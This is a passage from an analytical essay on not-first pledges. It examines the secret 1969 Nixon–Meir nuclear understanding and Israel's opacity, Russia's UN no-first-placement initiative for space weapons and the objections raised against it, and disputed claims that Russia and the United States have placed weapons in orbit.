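Meanwhile, American officials were becoming less sure that they could still prevent Israel from acquiring nuclear weapons. A State Department briefing paper for Meir's visit, cleared by the CIA and other agencies, concluded that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". Some analysts doubted that Israel had assembled a complete weapon, but they agreed that it could do so soon.

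### The private meeting of 26 September

Nixon and Meir spoke alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. Nixon later told the American ambassador to Israel that he had dictated a record of the conversation, but nobody has found it in the archives of either country. When a Kissinger aide suggested in a note that the record be shown to the officials carrying out the policy, Kissinger wrote on the note that he had never seen the record. Meir never disclosed what Nixon had told her: "I could not quote him then, and I will not quote him now." Rabin wrote in his memoirs that the two leaders had reached informal understandings, which they did not record.

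The best evidence of what Nixon and Meir agreed is a report that Kissinger wrote afterwards. Cohen and Burr quote his statement that Nixon had stressed that his main concern was for Israel to "make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons or undertake a nuclear test program". But Kissinger was in a separate meeting with Rabin and the secretary of state at the time, and knew only what Nixon chose to tell him.

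Everything beyond this is inference. Cohen and Burr think that Nixon asked Meir to be candid and that she acknowledged in some form that Israel already had the capability, perhaps describing the weapons as a last resort. This is plausible, because Meir had wanted to tell the Americans the truth since the early 1960s, and Nixon said on television in 1992 that he knew for certain that Israel had the bomb, although he would not name his source. In 2006 Cohen and Burr called their account "informed speculation". Eight years later, in the National Security Archive's *Don't Like That Israel Has the Bomb?*, they wrote more firmly that the two leaders had made a secret deal in which Washington would tolerate Israeli nuclear weapons if Israel kept publicly silent about them. Both governments have since acted consistently with such a deal, but no document contains its terms.

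### A definition borrowed from the NPT

Rabin gave Kissinger informal answers within two weeks of the meeting. On possession, he said that Israel would "not become a nuclear power". Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin said only that his government preferred its own wording.

Israel formally replied on 15 October. It said that it could not say more about the NPT until it had a new government, and that it would not deploy missiles for at least three years, "as a result of the French embargo and other factors". It defined introduction as "the transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country". Rabin added only that this definition matched the language of the NPT.

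Richardson told Nixon that the definition was "not directly responsive" to the American request. He thought the missile answer in effect confirmed that Israel intended to deploy the Jericho eventually. Kissinger, who was easier to satisfy, advised Nixon to treat Israel's wording as a private promise to respect the NPT's ban on making or acquiring nuclear weapons. On that reading, Israel had promised not to possess a bomb, even though it refused to say so in those words.

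The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which supports a very different reading of Rabin's answer. If he used the term in that sense, Israel could have an unexploded bomb without becoming a nuclear-weapon country, which was close to the position he had taken with Warnke a year earlier. Taken literally, the answer did not restrain Israel at all, because the deadline had already passed by October 1969.

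Kissinger almost certainly noticed that Israel was avoiding the word "possess", since he had just questioned Rabin about it. He told Nixon on 6 November that the new formula would put "on our internal record a rationale for standing down". In July he had worried that accepting a secret Israeli bomb would leave the administration with a record it could not defend. He now had a sentence on file that an official could cite as an Israeli promise to remain a non-nuclear state. Those who wanted to stop pressing Israel could use it as a reason to do so, even though it gave Washington no information about Israel's weapons.

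### The end of American questions

The American visits to Dimona ended first. The team that went in July 1969 reported that Israeli restrictions had prevented a full examination, and the American ambassador asked Meir for another visit without success. Some of the visitors blamed their own government, which they felt would not support a real inspection. Cohen and Burr report that the White House later decided to end the visits without telling lower-level officials. In June 1970 a member of the State Department's Israel desk was still trying to arrange a visit. Laird recalled that Kissinger had kept the proposal away from the senior officials' review group because he feared they would outvote him.

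On 23 February 1970 Rabin went alone to Kissinger's office and told him that, in light of the conversation between Nixon and Meir, Israel had "no intention to sign the NPT". He also wanted an assurance that Washington would not link the treaty to arms sales. Kissinger was noncommittal but promised to pass the message on. The United States had now lost both its regular access to Dimona and its hope of international inspections under the treaty, so it could no longer check the promise that Kissinger had read into Rabin's October answer.

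By 1975 the State Department was preserving the ambiguity in its dealings with Congress. When a congressman asked the department what it knew about the Israeli programme, the CIA was willing to state its belief that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons, but State Department officials wanted a much vaguer answer. They feared that if their statement leaked, it "would have the effect of fact" and cause political trouble in the Middle East and among American allies. Given Warnke's letter, telling Congress that Israel possessed nuclear weapons would also have meant reporting that Israel had broken its pledge by the American definition.

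### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, which watched for nuclear explosions, detected a double flash over the ocean between Africa and Antarctica, of the kind that a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces. The journalist Arvind Dilawar, citing a 2021 paper from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that American intelligence believed the flash was an Israeli test conducted with South African logistical help. A National Security Council memorandum from a month later, which the research organisation NTI lists among its sources on Israel, was titled "South Atlantic Nuclear Event".

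A panel President Carter appointed to examine the evidence rejected the conclusion that Israel had tested a weapon, and Israel has never acknowledged a test. The satellite's signal could not show who had caused the flash, so the case against Israel depended on other intelligence and on the small number of countries that might have had a device to test.

If the flash was an Israeli test, it broke the condition Kissinger attributed to Nixon, which ruled out a test programme. It may not have broken Israel's public pledge not to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, because the explosion would have taken place thousands of miles away. If Rabin's 1968 criterion required both a test and a public declaration, a test that Israel never admitted would also not have counted as introduction. Kissinger's version was stricter but private, so Israel could answer a public accusation by citing the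 narrower wording of its pledge.

### Vanunu's photographs

Much more direct evidence appeared in 1986. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the *Sunday Times* of London photographs and a detailed description of an underground plant where Israel separated plutonium. Nuclear scientists who examined his material for the newspaper found it credible, and on 5 October the *Sunday Times* reported that Israel had probably made 100 to 200 weapons. The photographs were good evidence of production, but the number of weapons was an estimate based on how much plutonium Vanunu thought the plant had produced.

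The Israeli government did not confirm the article and repeated that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region. Before the article appeared, Israeli agents had lured Vanunu from London to Rome, abducted him and taken him to Israel. An Israeli court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he served 18 years in prison. The prosecution made his account difficult to dismiss as an invention, but it did not require the government to say what Israel had.

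Vanunu had shown that Israel was in breach of its pledge under the American definition of 1968. Nothing had changed under Rabin's definition, because an employee's disclosure is not a declaration by the state. The episode also tested Kissinger's theory that public knowledge would set off the international consequences. The Israeli programme was now in the newspapers, yet no Arab state left the NPT over it. Governments seem to have been able to tolerate the programme being widely known as long as Israel did not officially confirm it. Kissinger had been right to worry about publicity, but he had probably underestimated this tolerance.

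### The arsenal in 2026

Israel has continued to repeat the pledge while outsiders have estimated the size of its arsenal. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* describes a study that Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists published on 10 November 2026. They estimate that Israel has 90 nuclear warheads, the same number as in the federation's 2021 estimate. An estimate from about 2014 was 80. *מחקר* (2026), a report from the Israeli news outlet ערוץ 7, adds that the researchers think Israel has hundreds of kilograms of plutonium, so it may be able to assemble more warheads than it has now.

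These figures are uncertain because Israel confirms none of them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also lists Israel among the world's nine nuclear-armed states, but its tables summarise work that the same specialists publish through the federation and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Agreement between the two organisations is therefore not independent confirmation.

According to ynet's *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה* (2026), the study's researchers consider the old reactor at Dimona to be deteriorating and near the end of its life. Satellite images from this year show a new round structure there of about the same diameter. A replacement reactor is an obvious possibility, but the researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions from commercial images, and nobody outside the programme has confirmed what the building is for. The study also describes an upgraded Jericho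 missile that could reach 4,000 kilometres, about eight times the range that American officials estimated in 1969.

Some members of Congress now want Washington to end the silence about Israel's nuclear weapons that the State Department defended in 1975. In May 2026 thirty House Democrats, led by Joaquin Castro of Texas, wrote to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, asking for greater transparency about the Israeli programme. They argued that after the American and Israeli war against Iran, Congress needed to understand the nuclear balance in the region. They also doubted that the United States could have a consistent policy against proliferation there while refusing to discuss Israel's weapons. The signatories were a small minority of the House, and their letter did not oblige the administration to change anything.

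### What Israel gave up

Israel has not openly tested a nuclear weapon or declared that it has one. Cohen and Burr note that it did neither even in the worst hours of the 1973 war, when it had a strong motive to frighten Egypt and Syria after their surprise attack. Without a test, Israel was less certain that its designs would work, and it could not openly threaten to use weapons it had not declared. Rabin had told Warnke in 1968 that deterrence needed "public acknowledgment".

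The pledge and the understanding left Israel free to separate plutonium, build warheads and improve its missiles, much as an AI developer that delays a release can continue to train the model. The one definite limit Israel accepted on its missiles lasted three years, and Rabin attributed it mainly to a French arms embargo.

Even Israel's restraint on testing may owe less to the pledge than it seems to. By late 1966, almost three years before Nixon met Meir, Israel could have built a bomb and had decided not to test one. It had its own reasons for caution, including the risk that Egypt would attack Dimona or ask Moscow for nuclear protection. The 1969 understanding probably reinforced this choice by securing American tolerance, which Israel would have risked losing if it tested openly.

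### Opacity and its critics

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, a practice known as nuclear opacity. The defence of this policy still relies largely on Kissinger's argument that an Arab government facing no declared Israeli bomb is under less pressure at home to build or borrow one. Washington can oppose proliferation elsewhere without a public quarrel with Israel, and Israel keeps much of the deterrent value of its weapons because its enemies believe they exist. Supporters can also point out that no Arab state has acquired a nuclear weapon since 1969. That is weak evidence, since Iraq and Libya both ran secret weapons programmes while Israel maintained this policy, and other countries' sanctions, threats and attacks did much to stop them.

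Avner Cohen, the historian who did most to uncover the story of the pledge, considers the practice outdated. In their 2006 article, he and Burr argued that total secrecy is inconsistent with liberal democracy, because citizens cannot hold a government to account for weapons it will not discuss. They thought the secrecy also harms the United States by inviting the charge that Washington treats Israel differently from everyone else. They preferred the openness of the American nuclear agreement with India, then under negotiation, though they found that agreement problematic. They also argued that governments cannot properly discuss a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, or a place for Israel in a revised NPT, until Israel admits that it has nuclear weapons.

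This last criticism has merit, because negotiators cannot agree to limit, count or inspect an arsenal whose owner does not admit that it exists. But acknowledging the arsenal would not by itself lead to limits, and it might provoke the regional reaction that opacity is supposed to prevent. Cohen and Burr made a stronger case that secrecy blocks arms control than that openness would produce it.

An article from the BESA Center (2026), an Israeli research institute, also criticises opacity, but argues that more explicit threats would deter Iran and its allied armed groups. It proposes that Israel move quickly, by small steps, from "deliberate nuclear ambiguity" to "selective nuclear disclosure". Cohen wants openness for accountability and arms control, whereas this proposal would use it to make the weapons more effective.

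Selective disclosure would also be hard to reconcile with the pledge. The article describes Iran as "still pre-nuclear", so on that description no rival has introduced nuclear weapons first. An official Israeli statement about its weapons would supply the public declaration that Rabin treated as part of introduction. Israel could then argue only that a declaration without a test does not amount to introduction.

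## Russia's pledge not to be first to place weapons in space

Russia gave its pledge in public at the United Nations, whereas Israel first gave its pledge to a single government and argued with that government in private about what it meant. Russia tells any government that wants a definition to provide one itself.

### The gap in the Outer Space Treaty

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. It also bans testing any type of weapon on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but it does not mention other weapons in orbit, so a state could orbit a laser or an explosive interceptor without breaking it. In its concept paper, *No First Placement (NFP) of Weapons in Outer Space*, Russia calls this a legal gap that covers both conventional arms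 and new weapon technologies.

A special session of the UN General Assembly made preventing an arms race in space a priority in 1978, and the subject has been on the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, since 1985. Russia and China introduced a draft treaty there in 2008 and revised it in 2014. The draft, usually called the PPWT, would ban weapons in space and forbid states to use or threaten force against objects there. Russia blames the lack of progress on the Conference's failure to agree on a programme of work and on American opposition to any binding arrangement. It presents its pledge as a provisional measure until a treaty enters into force.

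### From Andropov's promise to the 2004 pledge

The Soviet Union had made a narrower promise two decades earlier. On 18 August 1983 its leader, Yuri Andropov, told visiting American senators that his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons of any type into space, as long as other countries, including the United States, also refrained. By then the Soviet Union had spent years testing a satellite that approached its target in orbit and exploded. The word "first" therefore made sense only if those tests did not count as putting a weapon into space, or if Andropov was counting from the day he spoke. The United States was developing an anti-satellite missile that would be launched from a fighter aircraft and climb to its target without entering orbit. Andropov's wording left unclear whether such a missile would release Moscow from its promise.

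On 5 October 2004 Russia told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that it would not be the first to place weapons of any kind in outer space. It called on the other UN members to do the same. This went further than Andropov's promise, because "any kind" covers weapons aimed at the ground as well as those aimed at satellites. Russia did not name a rival, so on the ordinary reading the pledge would no longer bind it once any other state placed weapons in space.

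A state joins the initiative by pledging, publicly and in good faith, not to be the first to place weapons in space. Russia sets no other requirement. The state may make the pledge alone, together with another state, or as part of a wider document, and it may add a definition of a space weapon or a means of verification. Russia's paper sets no terms for withdrawal, such as a notice period.

### What resolution 80/20 asks of states

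The General Assembly has adopted a resolution on the pledge every year since 2014. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, Brazil and China were among its original co-authors. The twelfth, resolution 80/20 of 1 December 2025, has seven operative paragraphs, only two of which concern the pledge directly.

In the fifth paragraph, the UN General Assembly supports efforts towards "globalizing the international initiative". In the sixth, it encourages all states, especially spacefaring ones, "to consider the possibility of upholding, as appropriate," a commitment not to be first. A government that votes for this agrees only to consider making the commitment, and "as appropriate" lets it decide that the commitment does not suit its circumstances.

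The third paragraph urges the Conference on Disarmament to start substantive work based on the revised PPWT, so a government that likes the pledge but dislikes that draft treaty has to accept or reject the two together. The fourth says that other measures may help keep weapons out of space until states conclude an agreement. The remaining paragraphs restate the goal, confirm the Conference's primary role in negotiations and put the subject on the following year's agenda.

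### Who has joined and how states vote

A footnote to the resolution lists 37 states that have made the commitment, including Russia. The initiative grew quickly at first. In December 2015 TASS counted eleven adherents besides Russia, and the concept paper, which appears to date from 2023, lists 32 states in all. Burkina Faso, Madagascar, Mali, Uganda and Zimbabwe joined later. RIA Novosti, another Russian state agency, still gave the total as 37 on 21 October 2026.

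The list includes Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but not the United States, China, India, Japan or any member of the European Union. When the Assembly published it in December 2025, Russia was the only state on it that had put a satellite into orbit with its own rocket. The other 36 could not yet have placed a weapon in space without help. China is absent even though it wrote the draft treaty with Russia and helped to write the original resolution.

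Many more states vote for the resolution than make the pledge. The First Committee, in which every UN member has a seat, votes on the draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes in December. Defense News gives the number of votes in favour in 2015 and names some of the states that opposed the resolution. The later figures come from the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*, *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025) and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

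| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2015 | 129 | United States, Georgia and Ukraine, among others | EU states, among others |
| First Committee, autumn 2024 | 123 | 52 | 6 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 121 | 52 | 5 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 123 | 52 | 5 |

Support has hardly changed in ten years, but opposition has grown from a handful of states to 52. Most of the new opponents had probably abstained before. In 2015 the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that the EU states had given in to American pressure by abstaining for a second year. A decade later, no EU state abstained in the Assembly. The five abstainers were Argentina, Côte d'Ivoire, Panama, Papua New Guinea and Switzerland. Argentina's abstention is odd, because the Assembly lists it as one of the 37 states that have made the pledge.

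Governments disagree more about Russia's method than about its stated goal. On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly adopted a general resolution on preventing an arms race in space by 177 votes to 2, with one abstention. At least fifty governments that did not vote against it still rejected Russia's method. They and earlier critics have raised five main objections, and Russia answers all five in its concept paper.

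### The missing definition

Robert Wood, the American delegate in 2015, complained that without a definition of a weapon in space, states would "not have any mutual understanding of the operative terminology". The Moscow Times reports that Wood thought this would make the pledge difficult to enforce or verify. France, Britain and the United States repeated the objection in a joint statement in 2025.

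Besides its comparison with the 1967 treaty, Russia replies that states have no agreed definition of terrorism either, yet nobody questions the need to fight it together. The analogy does little to help Russia's case. Governments can cooperate against a group that they all regard as terrorist, but without an agreed definition they cooperate badly or not at all when some of them consider the group a resistance movement. A not-first pledge matters most in the equivalent case, when governments disagree about whether a satellite is for repairs or is a weapon.

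Russia also points out that critics could use the definition of a weapon in outer space in Article I of the PPWT. The revised text of 2014 defines it as an object in space, or a component of one, produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt the normal functioning of objects in space, in the air or on the ground. The definition also covers objects meant to harm people or the parts of the biosphere on which they depend, whatever physical principle the weapon uses. A device counts as placed in space if it orbits the Earth at least once, follows part of an orbit before leaving it, or stays permanently in space or on a celestial body other than the Earth.

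This would settle several questions that the pledge alone leaves open. An orbiting jammer built to block another satellite's signals would count as a weapon even if it never did any physical damage. An interceptor like the Soviet one of the Andropov era would count once it had completed an orbit, even in a test. A missile launched from the ground or an aircraft that hits a satellite without entering orbit would not count, nor would a ballistic missile that only passes through space on its way to a target on the ground.

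Borrowing the definition in Article I would not settle how to treat dual-use equipment. Under Article I, a satellite with a robotic arm for gripping other satellites is a weapon only if it was produced or converted to do harm. The evidence for that is in design documents and orders, which other governments cannot read. The word "converted" adds a difficulty, because an operator might turn a repair satellite into an attacker by sending it new instructions, without any change that an observer could see. Two governments that both borrowed the definition could therefore still disagree about whether a particular satellite was a weapon.

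In November 2025 the American delegate told the First Committee that the PPWT "does not define what a weapon in outer space is". Article I does contain a definition, but an outsider can seldom apply it, which is a stronger objection. New Zealand came closer to this objection when it linked its doubts about definitions and verification to the "dual-use nature of many space capabilities".

The definition is also optional, and Russia remarks that none of its critics has either borrowed it or written another.

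### Verification and the UN's own test

Critics also object that nobody can check whether a state is keeping the pledge. Russia answers that verification of a political commitment "may be desirable but not obligatory". It cites the moratorium on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons, which the United States, Britain and France observe without outside checks or complaints about their absence. Russia calls their objection to the space pledge a double standard and says anyone who wants verification is free to propose it.

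The charge of inconsistency has some force, but a moratorium needs much less verification because a state can lift it whatever the others do. Under a not-first pledge, a state is free to place weapons only after another state has done so. If a rival does this secretly, a state that has kept its pledge is free to respond but does not know it. States therefore need detection to know when the pledge no longer binds them, as well as to catch violations.

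The third objection is that the pledge does not meet the standards that a UN group of governmental experts set for transparency and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make states' behaviour easier to predict. A measure must be clear, practical and proven to work by at least one state. Other states must be able to confirm that a government is applying it, and it must reduce the causes of mistrust and miscalculation. Russia says that the growing number of participants and the broad support for the UN resolution have proven that the pledge is effective.

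This is the weakest of the five replies. The number of supporters shows that the pledge is popular, but almost none of them can launch a weapon, so their restraint is poor evidence that the pledge restrains anyone. The reply also doesn't address the second standard, which requires that other states be able to confirm the pledge. Russia cannot easily claim to meet that standard while maintaining that verification is unnecessary. Its better evidence is the experts' 2013 consensus report, which took note of the states pursuing a no-first-placement policy, though the experts could do so without finding that the policy works.

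Russia's conduct has made the third standard harder to meet. Switzerland said in 2025 that anti-satellite weapon tests by Russia, the resolution's promoter, had reinforced its reservations about the resolution. France, Britain and the United States cited Russia's possible plans to put a nuclear weapon in space. Russia denies having such plans, and the 1967 treaty would forbid carrying them out. Whatever Russia intends, the pledge has not reduced these governments' mistrust.

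In the concept paper, Russia complains that nobody has proposed a viable alternative, and concludes that critics who offer none must either approve of American plans to put weapons in space or have such plans of their own. Russia overlooks the British proposal to reduce threats through norms of responsible behaviour, which restricts what states do in space instead of what they put there. This has the advantage that other states can often see a dangerous manoeuvre but cannot see what a satellite was built for. In November 2025 the First Committee adopted a British draft decision on such norms by 165 votes to 7, with 2 abstentions, although according to Cuba the text only kept the subject on the agenda. Pakistan, which has made the no-first-placement pledge, abstained because the proposal does not address the capabilities that states develop for fighting in space. Cuba, which has also made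 the pledge, feared that voluntary norms would distract governments from a binding treaty.

### Weapons that stay on the ground

A state can destroy a satellite without placing a weapon in orbit. In 2007 China hit one of its own old weather satellites with a ground-launched missile, leaving a large cloud of debris. Wood objected in 2015 that the Russian initiative did not address such weapons and could therefore increase mistrust. New Zealand still cites this omission as a reason for voting against the resolution.

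Russia accepts that the pledge does not directly cover anti-satellite weapons. It argues that the initiative deals with the most urgent threat and is not "one size fits all". It also claims that the pledge would discourage these weapons indirectly, because once every spacefaring nation had joined, countries would have less reason to develop them and spending heavily on them would become pointless.

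This would follow if anti-satellite missiles were useful only for shooting down weapons in orbit. But armies also depend on satellites for intelligence and communications, and Wood pointed out that states at war could shoot these down to deprive an enemy of both. Those satellites would still be targets even if no state placed weapons in orbit. The pledge might even make ground-based missiles more attractive, because a state could build them to threaten satellites without breaking its promise. Some governments have since pledged separately not to carry out destructive tests of these missiles.

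The omission also means that a state planning to attack satellites from the ground can join the initiative without giving anything up, while a state that wants interceptors in orbit, perhaps to stop ballistic missiles, would have to drop its plan or wait for another state to place weapons in space first. A government that wants such interceptors therefore has a good reason to refuse, though this does not make Russia's proposal insincere.

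### Would universal adoption leave no second placement?

The fifth objection is that a promise not to be first implicitly permits a state to place weapons in space once another has done so. New Zealand told the First Committee that the resolution's narrow focus "risks implying tacit approval for second and subsequent placements". Some supporters share this worry and back the pledge in the hope of an unconditional one. Mexico voted in favour but said that its vote did not endorse any "supposed right" to place weapons in space because another state had done so first, or in response to an attack. Costa Rica also voted in favour, and called such weapons unacceptable in any circumstances, whether placed first, second or third. India described the pledge as a useful initial step that could not replace substantive legal measures.

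Russia's answer, that nobody can be second if everyone has promised not to be first, contains two conclusions. The first, that no weapon will be in space, follows if every capable state joins and complies, and they all mean the same thing by placing a weapon. The second, that states will have no reason to develop space weapons, also requires each state to be confident that the others will keep complying for at least as long as it would need to catch up if they stopped.

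A simple calculation shows how much confidence that takes. Suppose a state needs several years to develop a space weapon. Let *p* be the probability that a rival places one in space within that time, *L* the state's loss from being unprepared, and *C* the cost of preparing now. If preparation would prevent the whole loss, it is worth the cost whenever *pL* > *C*. If *L* is fifty times *C*, a probability above 2 per cent is enough. Universal adoption of the pledge would lower *p*, but *p* would be unlikely to fall to zero because a state could withdraw from a political commitment immediately. Each state that prepared as a precaution would also raise its rivals' estimate of *p*.

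Russia evidently sees a substantial chance that space weapons will be deployed. In the concept paper, it says that unless some arrangement prevents deployment, it is "just a matter of time" and depends on how American, French or other leaders see their security.

Even if every state made the pledge, it could also fail because states fail to detect a violation or wrongly think they have detected one. If a state secretly places a weapon in space, its rivals keep a promise that it has already broken, which gives it an advantage. False detection can defeat the pledge even when nobody cheats. Suppose every spacefaring state has joined and written its own definition of a weapon, as Russia allows. One launches a satellite with a robotic arm to repair its other satellites. A second state, which counts anything able to do damage as a weapon, concludes that the first placement has happened and puts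 an interceptor into orbit. The first state counts only objects built as weapons, so it regards the interceptor as the first placement and launches one of its own. Both states now have weapons in space, and each believes it kept its pledge.

Russia's reply to the first objection therefore undermines its reply to the fifth. If states may define a weapon as they like, a promise by all of them not to be the first to place weapons in space does not ensure that none of them will. The PPWT definition would remove part of the danger if all the parties adopted it, because the second state would know that a repair satellite was not a breach. It would still have to find out whether the satellite really was for repairs, and the initiative has no inspectors and no body to rule on the dispute.

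Russia has said that it is open to discussing a complete ban on placing weapons in space if other states propose one. In October 2026 Konstantin Vorontsov, a senior arms control official at the Russian Foreign Ministry, urged UN members to accept national and international legal obligations not to place weapons of any kind there. Vesti, a Russian state broadcaster, had reported in July that the ministry would also keep promoting the not-first pledge. Under an unconditional ban, a state could not place weapons in space even if another state had done so first, so a state that mistook a repair satellite for a weapon could not use the mistake to justify launching its own. The ban would still need a definition of a space weapon that outsiders could apply and a way to check compliance, which critics say the PPWT also lacks.

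## Whether weapons have already been placed in orbit

In September 2026 the United States announced that it had weapons in orbit. It had accused Russia of the same thing since at least 2020, and Russia had denied it. If both countries have placed weapons in space, Russia broke its pledge only if it went first, and neither government has published enough for an outsider to tell which did.

### A fast object from an inspector satellite

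The Russian military satellite Cosmos 2543 reached orbit in 2019, according to *US, Britain say Russia tested space-based anti-satellite weapon* (McCurdy, 2020). Russia describes it as an inspector, a satellite that flies close to others to examine them. American officials complained that it and a companion, Cosmos 2542, had manoeuvred near US government satellites in early 2020. On 15 July 2020 it released an object close to another Russian satellite.

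The release itself is well documented. US Space Command's statement, which SpaceNews reproduced, gave the object's public catalogue number, so anyone could look up its track. Defense One's *Russia Tests a Satellite That Rams Other Satellites, US Says* (2020) quotes an expert who estimated from open data that the object was released at roughly 200 metres a second, which is unusually fast. Spaceflight Now's *U.S. officials say Russia tested a new anti-satellite weapon* reported that there was no sign the object hit anything.

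Space Command called the event a non-destructive test of a space-based anti-satellite weapon. It argued that the release did not fit an inspector's mission and resembled Russian activity in orbit in 2017. The head of the British defence ministry's space directorate described a projectile "with the characteristics of a weapon", according to the news site Breaking Defense.

Russia's Foreign Ministry replied on 24 July that the inspector had examined a Russian satellite at close range and sent back useful data on its condition. The ministry also said the mission had endangered no other object and broken no rule of international law, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests ASAT Weapon, U.S. Says*.

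An inspection would explain the close approach, but a satellite does not need to eject an object at 200 metres a second to look at its neighbour, so the American explanation is more likely. It is still an inference from speed and position, and nobody outside Russia has published a design, an order or a picture showing what the object was.

American officials have also given different dates for a weapon test. Space Command dated it to July 2020. In May 2024 Robert Wood, who had criticised the not-first pledge in 2015 and was by then deputy ambassador to the United Nations, told the General Assembly that Russia had several conventional anti-satellite weapons in orbit and cited a test in 2019. Wood probably gave the year in which Cosmos 2543 reached orbit. For a promise about placing weapons, the relevant date is when the weapon reached orbit. If the satellite was a weapon, Russia placed it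 in 2019 and tested it the following summer. If the 2017 activity was a weapon test too, as Space Command's comparison suggests, Russia's first placement since the pledge came no later than 2017.

### Cosmos 2553 and the nuclear allegation

In February 2024 White House officials said that Russia was developing a space-based anti-satellite system that would violate the Outer Space Treaty. They later confirmed that the system was a nuclear weapon, according to The Space Review's *Russian research on space nukes and alternative counterspace weapons (part 1)*. Russia called the reports a "ruse". A nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable many satellites at once, including large commercial networks that would survive the loss of a few.

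That May, Mallory Stewart, a senior State Department arms control official, linked the programme to a satellite already in orbit. She did not name it but said no other spacecraft used its orbit, and observers soon identified it as Cosmos 2553. Russia had launched it in February 2022 to an altitude of 2,100 kilometres (SatNews, 2024). Russia said the satellite was testing electronics under heavy radiation. Stewart replied that radiation in that orbit was stronger than in ordinary low orbits but too weak for the accelerated testing Russia described.

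Her objection undermines the Russian explanation but doesn't prove the American one. Breaking Defense (2024) pointed out that no US official had claimed the satellite carried a nuclear weapon. SWP (2025), a paper from a German research institute, treats the existence of a Russian nuclear anti-satellite programme as apparently certain, but reports a consensus that Cosmos 2553 is not a live weapon. American media, citing government sources, have claimed that it carries a dummy warhead. If so, the satellite is a prototype that cannot explode, which makes it hard to call a weapon of mass destruction.

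Cosmos 2553 may no longer work. It began to tumble in November 2024, according to radar data from the tracking company LeoLabs described in Payload's *Tumbling Russian Sat Highlights Counterspace Threat*.

David (2026) reported in November, in *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*, that the US Defense Intelligence Agency still thinks Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. That same month, Grünwald (2026) wrote in *Sputnik-S* that Western intelligence services expected a launch within weeks, but the claim is second-hand and appeared in the magazine of a company that sells fighter jet flights.

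All of this concerns development, which both the pledge and the 1967 treaty permit. The pledge adds very little to the treaty here, because the treaty would forbid Russia to place a nuclear weapon in orbit even if another state had done so first.

### Why each side rejected the other's text

The nuclear allegation led to a vote in the Security Council on 24 April 2024. The United States and Japan had introduced a draft resolution with more than sixty co-sponsors. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it and China abstained, but Russia, a permanent member, vetoed it.

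The sponsors asked the Council to affirm the existing ban on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in space, and to urge states not to *develop* nuclear weapons designed for orbit, which the 1967 treaty does not forbid. UN Geneva's *General Assembly debates Russia's veto of space arms race resolution* reports that Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, objected both that the draft repeated existing obligations and that it created new ones without expert discussion. The first objection applies to the affirmation of the ban, and the second to the call against development. That call would have been awkward for a government with a nuclear anti-satellite programme under way.

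Russia and China had tried to widen the draft to cover weapons of every kind, but their amendment failed. China called the unamended draft neither comprehensive nor balanced. After the veto, Russia challenged Western governments to support its own resolution, which would ban all weapons in space "for all time" (quoted in Lederer, *Russia defends veto of UN resolution to prohibit nukes in outer space*). Wood called this a "diplomatic façade" because, by the American account, Russia already had such weapons in orbit.

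The argument moved to the General Assembly that autumn, where no state has a veto. Argentina, Japan and the United States sponsored a similar text, and Russia proposed two amendments in the First Committee. One would have extended the prohibition to "any other kinds of weapons", and the other called for negotiations on new binding agreements that were "reliably verifiable". Both failed, one by 41 votes to 66 and the other by 42 to 65, with 49 abstentions each time (Kuramitsu 2024, *UN Reaffirms Outer Space Treaty*). The Assembly adopted the resolution on 2 December by 167 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions.

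Russia argued that governments could read a text about weapons of mass destruction alone as permission to place other weapons in space. That reading is weak, because restating one prohibition does not repeal or waive any other. But Russia was right that the resolution left the rules on conventional weapons unchanged. Bruce Turner, the American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, accused Russia of trying to "hijack" a resolution on a focused topic and of refusing to discuss compromises.

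Many of Russia's usual supporters seem to have agreed with Turner. In the same committee that autumn, 123 states voted for the resolution on the not-first pledge, so each amendment lacked the votes of at least 81 of them. Russia's request for reliable verification is also hard to reconcile with its position that the not-first pledge does not need it.

Each government wanted to restrict the weapon that the other seemed more likely to deploy. The American text covered Russia's suspected nuclear satellite and left the United States free to build conventional interceptors. The Russian text would have banned those interceptors, but nobody could have enforced it against an "inspector" like Cosmos 2543 without first agreeing on whether the satellite was a weapon.

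### The American announcement

On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US secretary of the air force, told a conference near Washington that the country now had "on-orbit space control weapons". *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (Smith, 2026) reports that no public official had said this before. Meink would not describe the weapons, say exactly when the United States had launched them or discuss what it had tested. He said the disclosure was meant to deter rivals and that giving details could undermine that aim.

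Ynet's *US reveals it has deployed weapons in space* (2026) quotes a Space Force spokesman's definition of "space control", which covers physical and non-physical means of disrupting, degrading or destroying an adversary's capabilities, for attack or defence. The definition could cover a jammer or a satellite that rams others. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation thought jammers more likely because they leave no debris. The foundation's survey of such weapons describes Russian and Chinese jammers in orbit, and she assumed that the United States had them too. She considered it new for a government to acknowledge an object designed as a weapon, since officials had previously spoken only of satellites that could serve as one.

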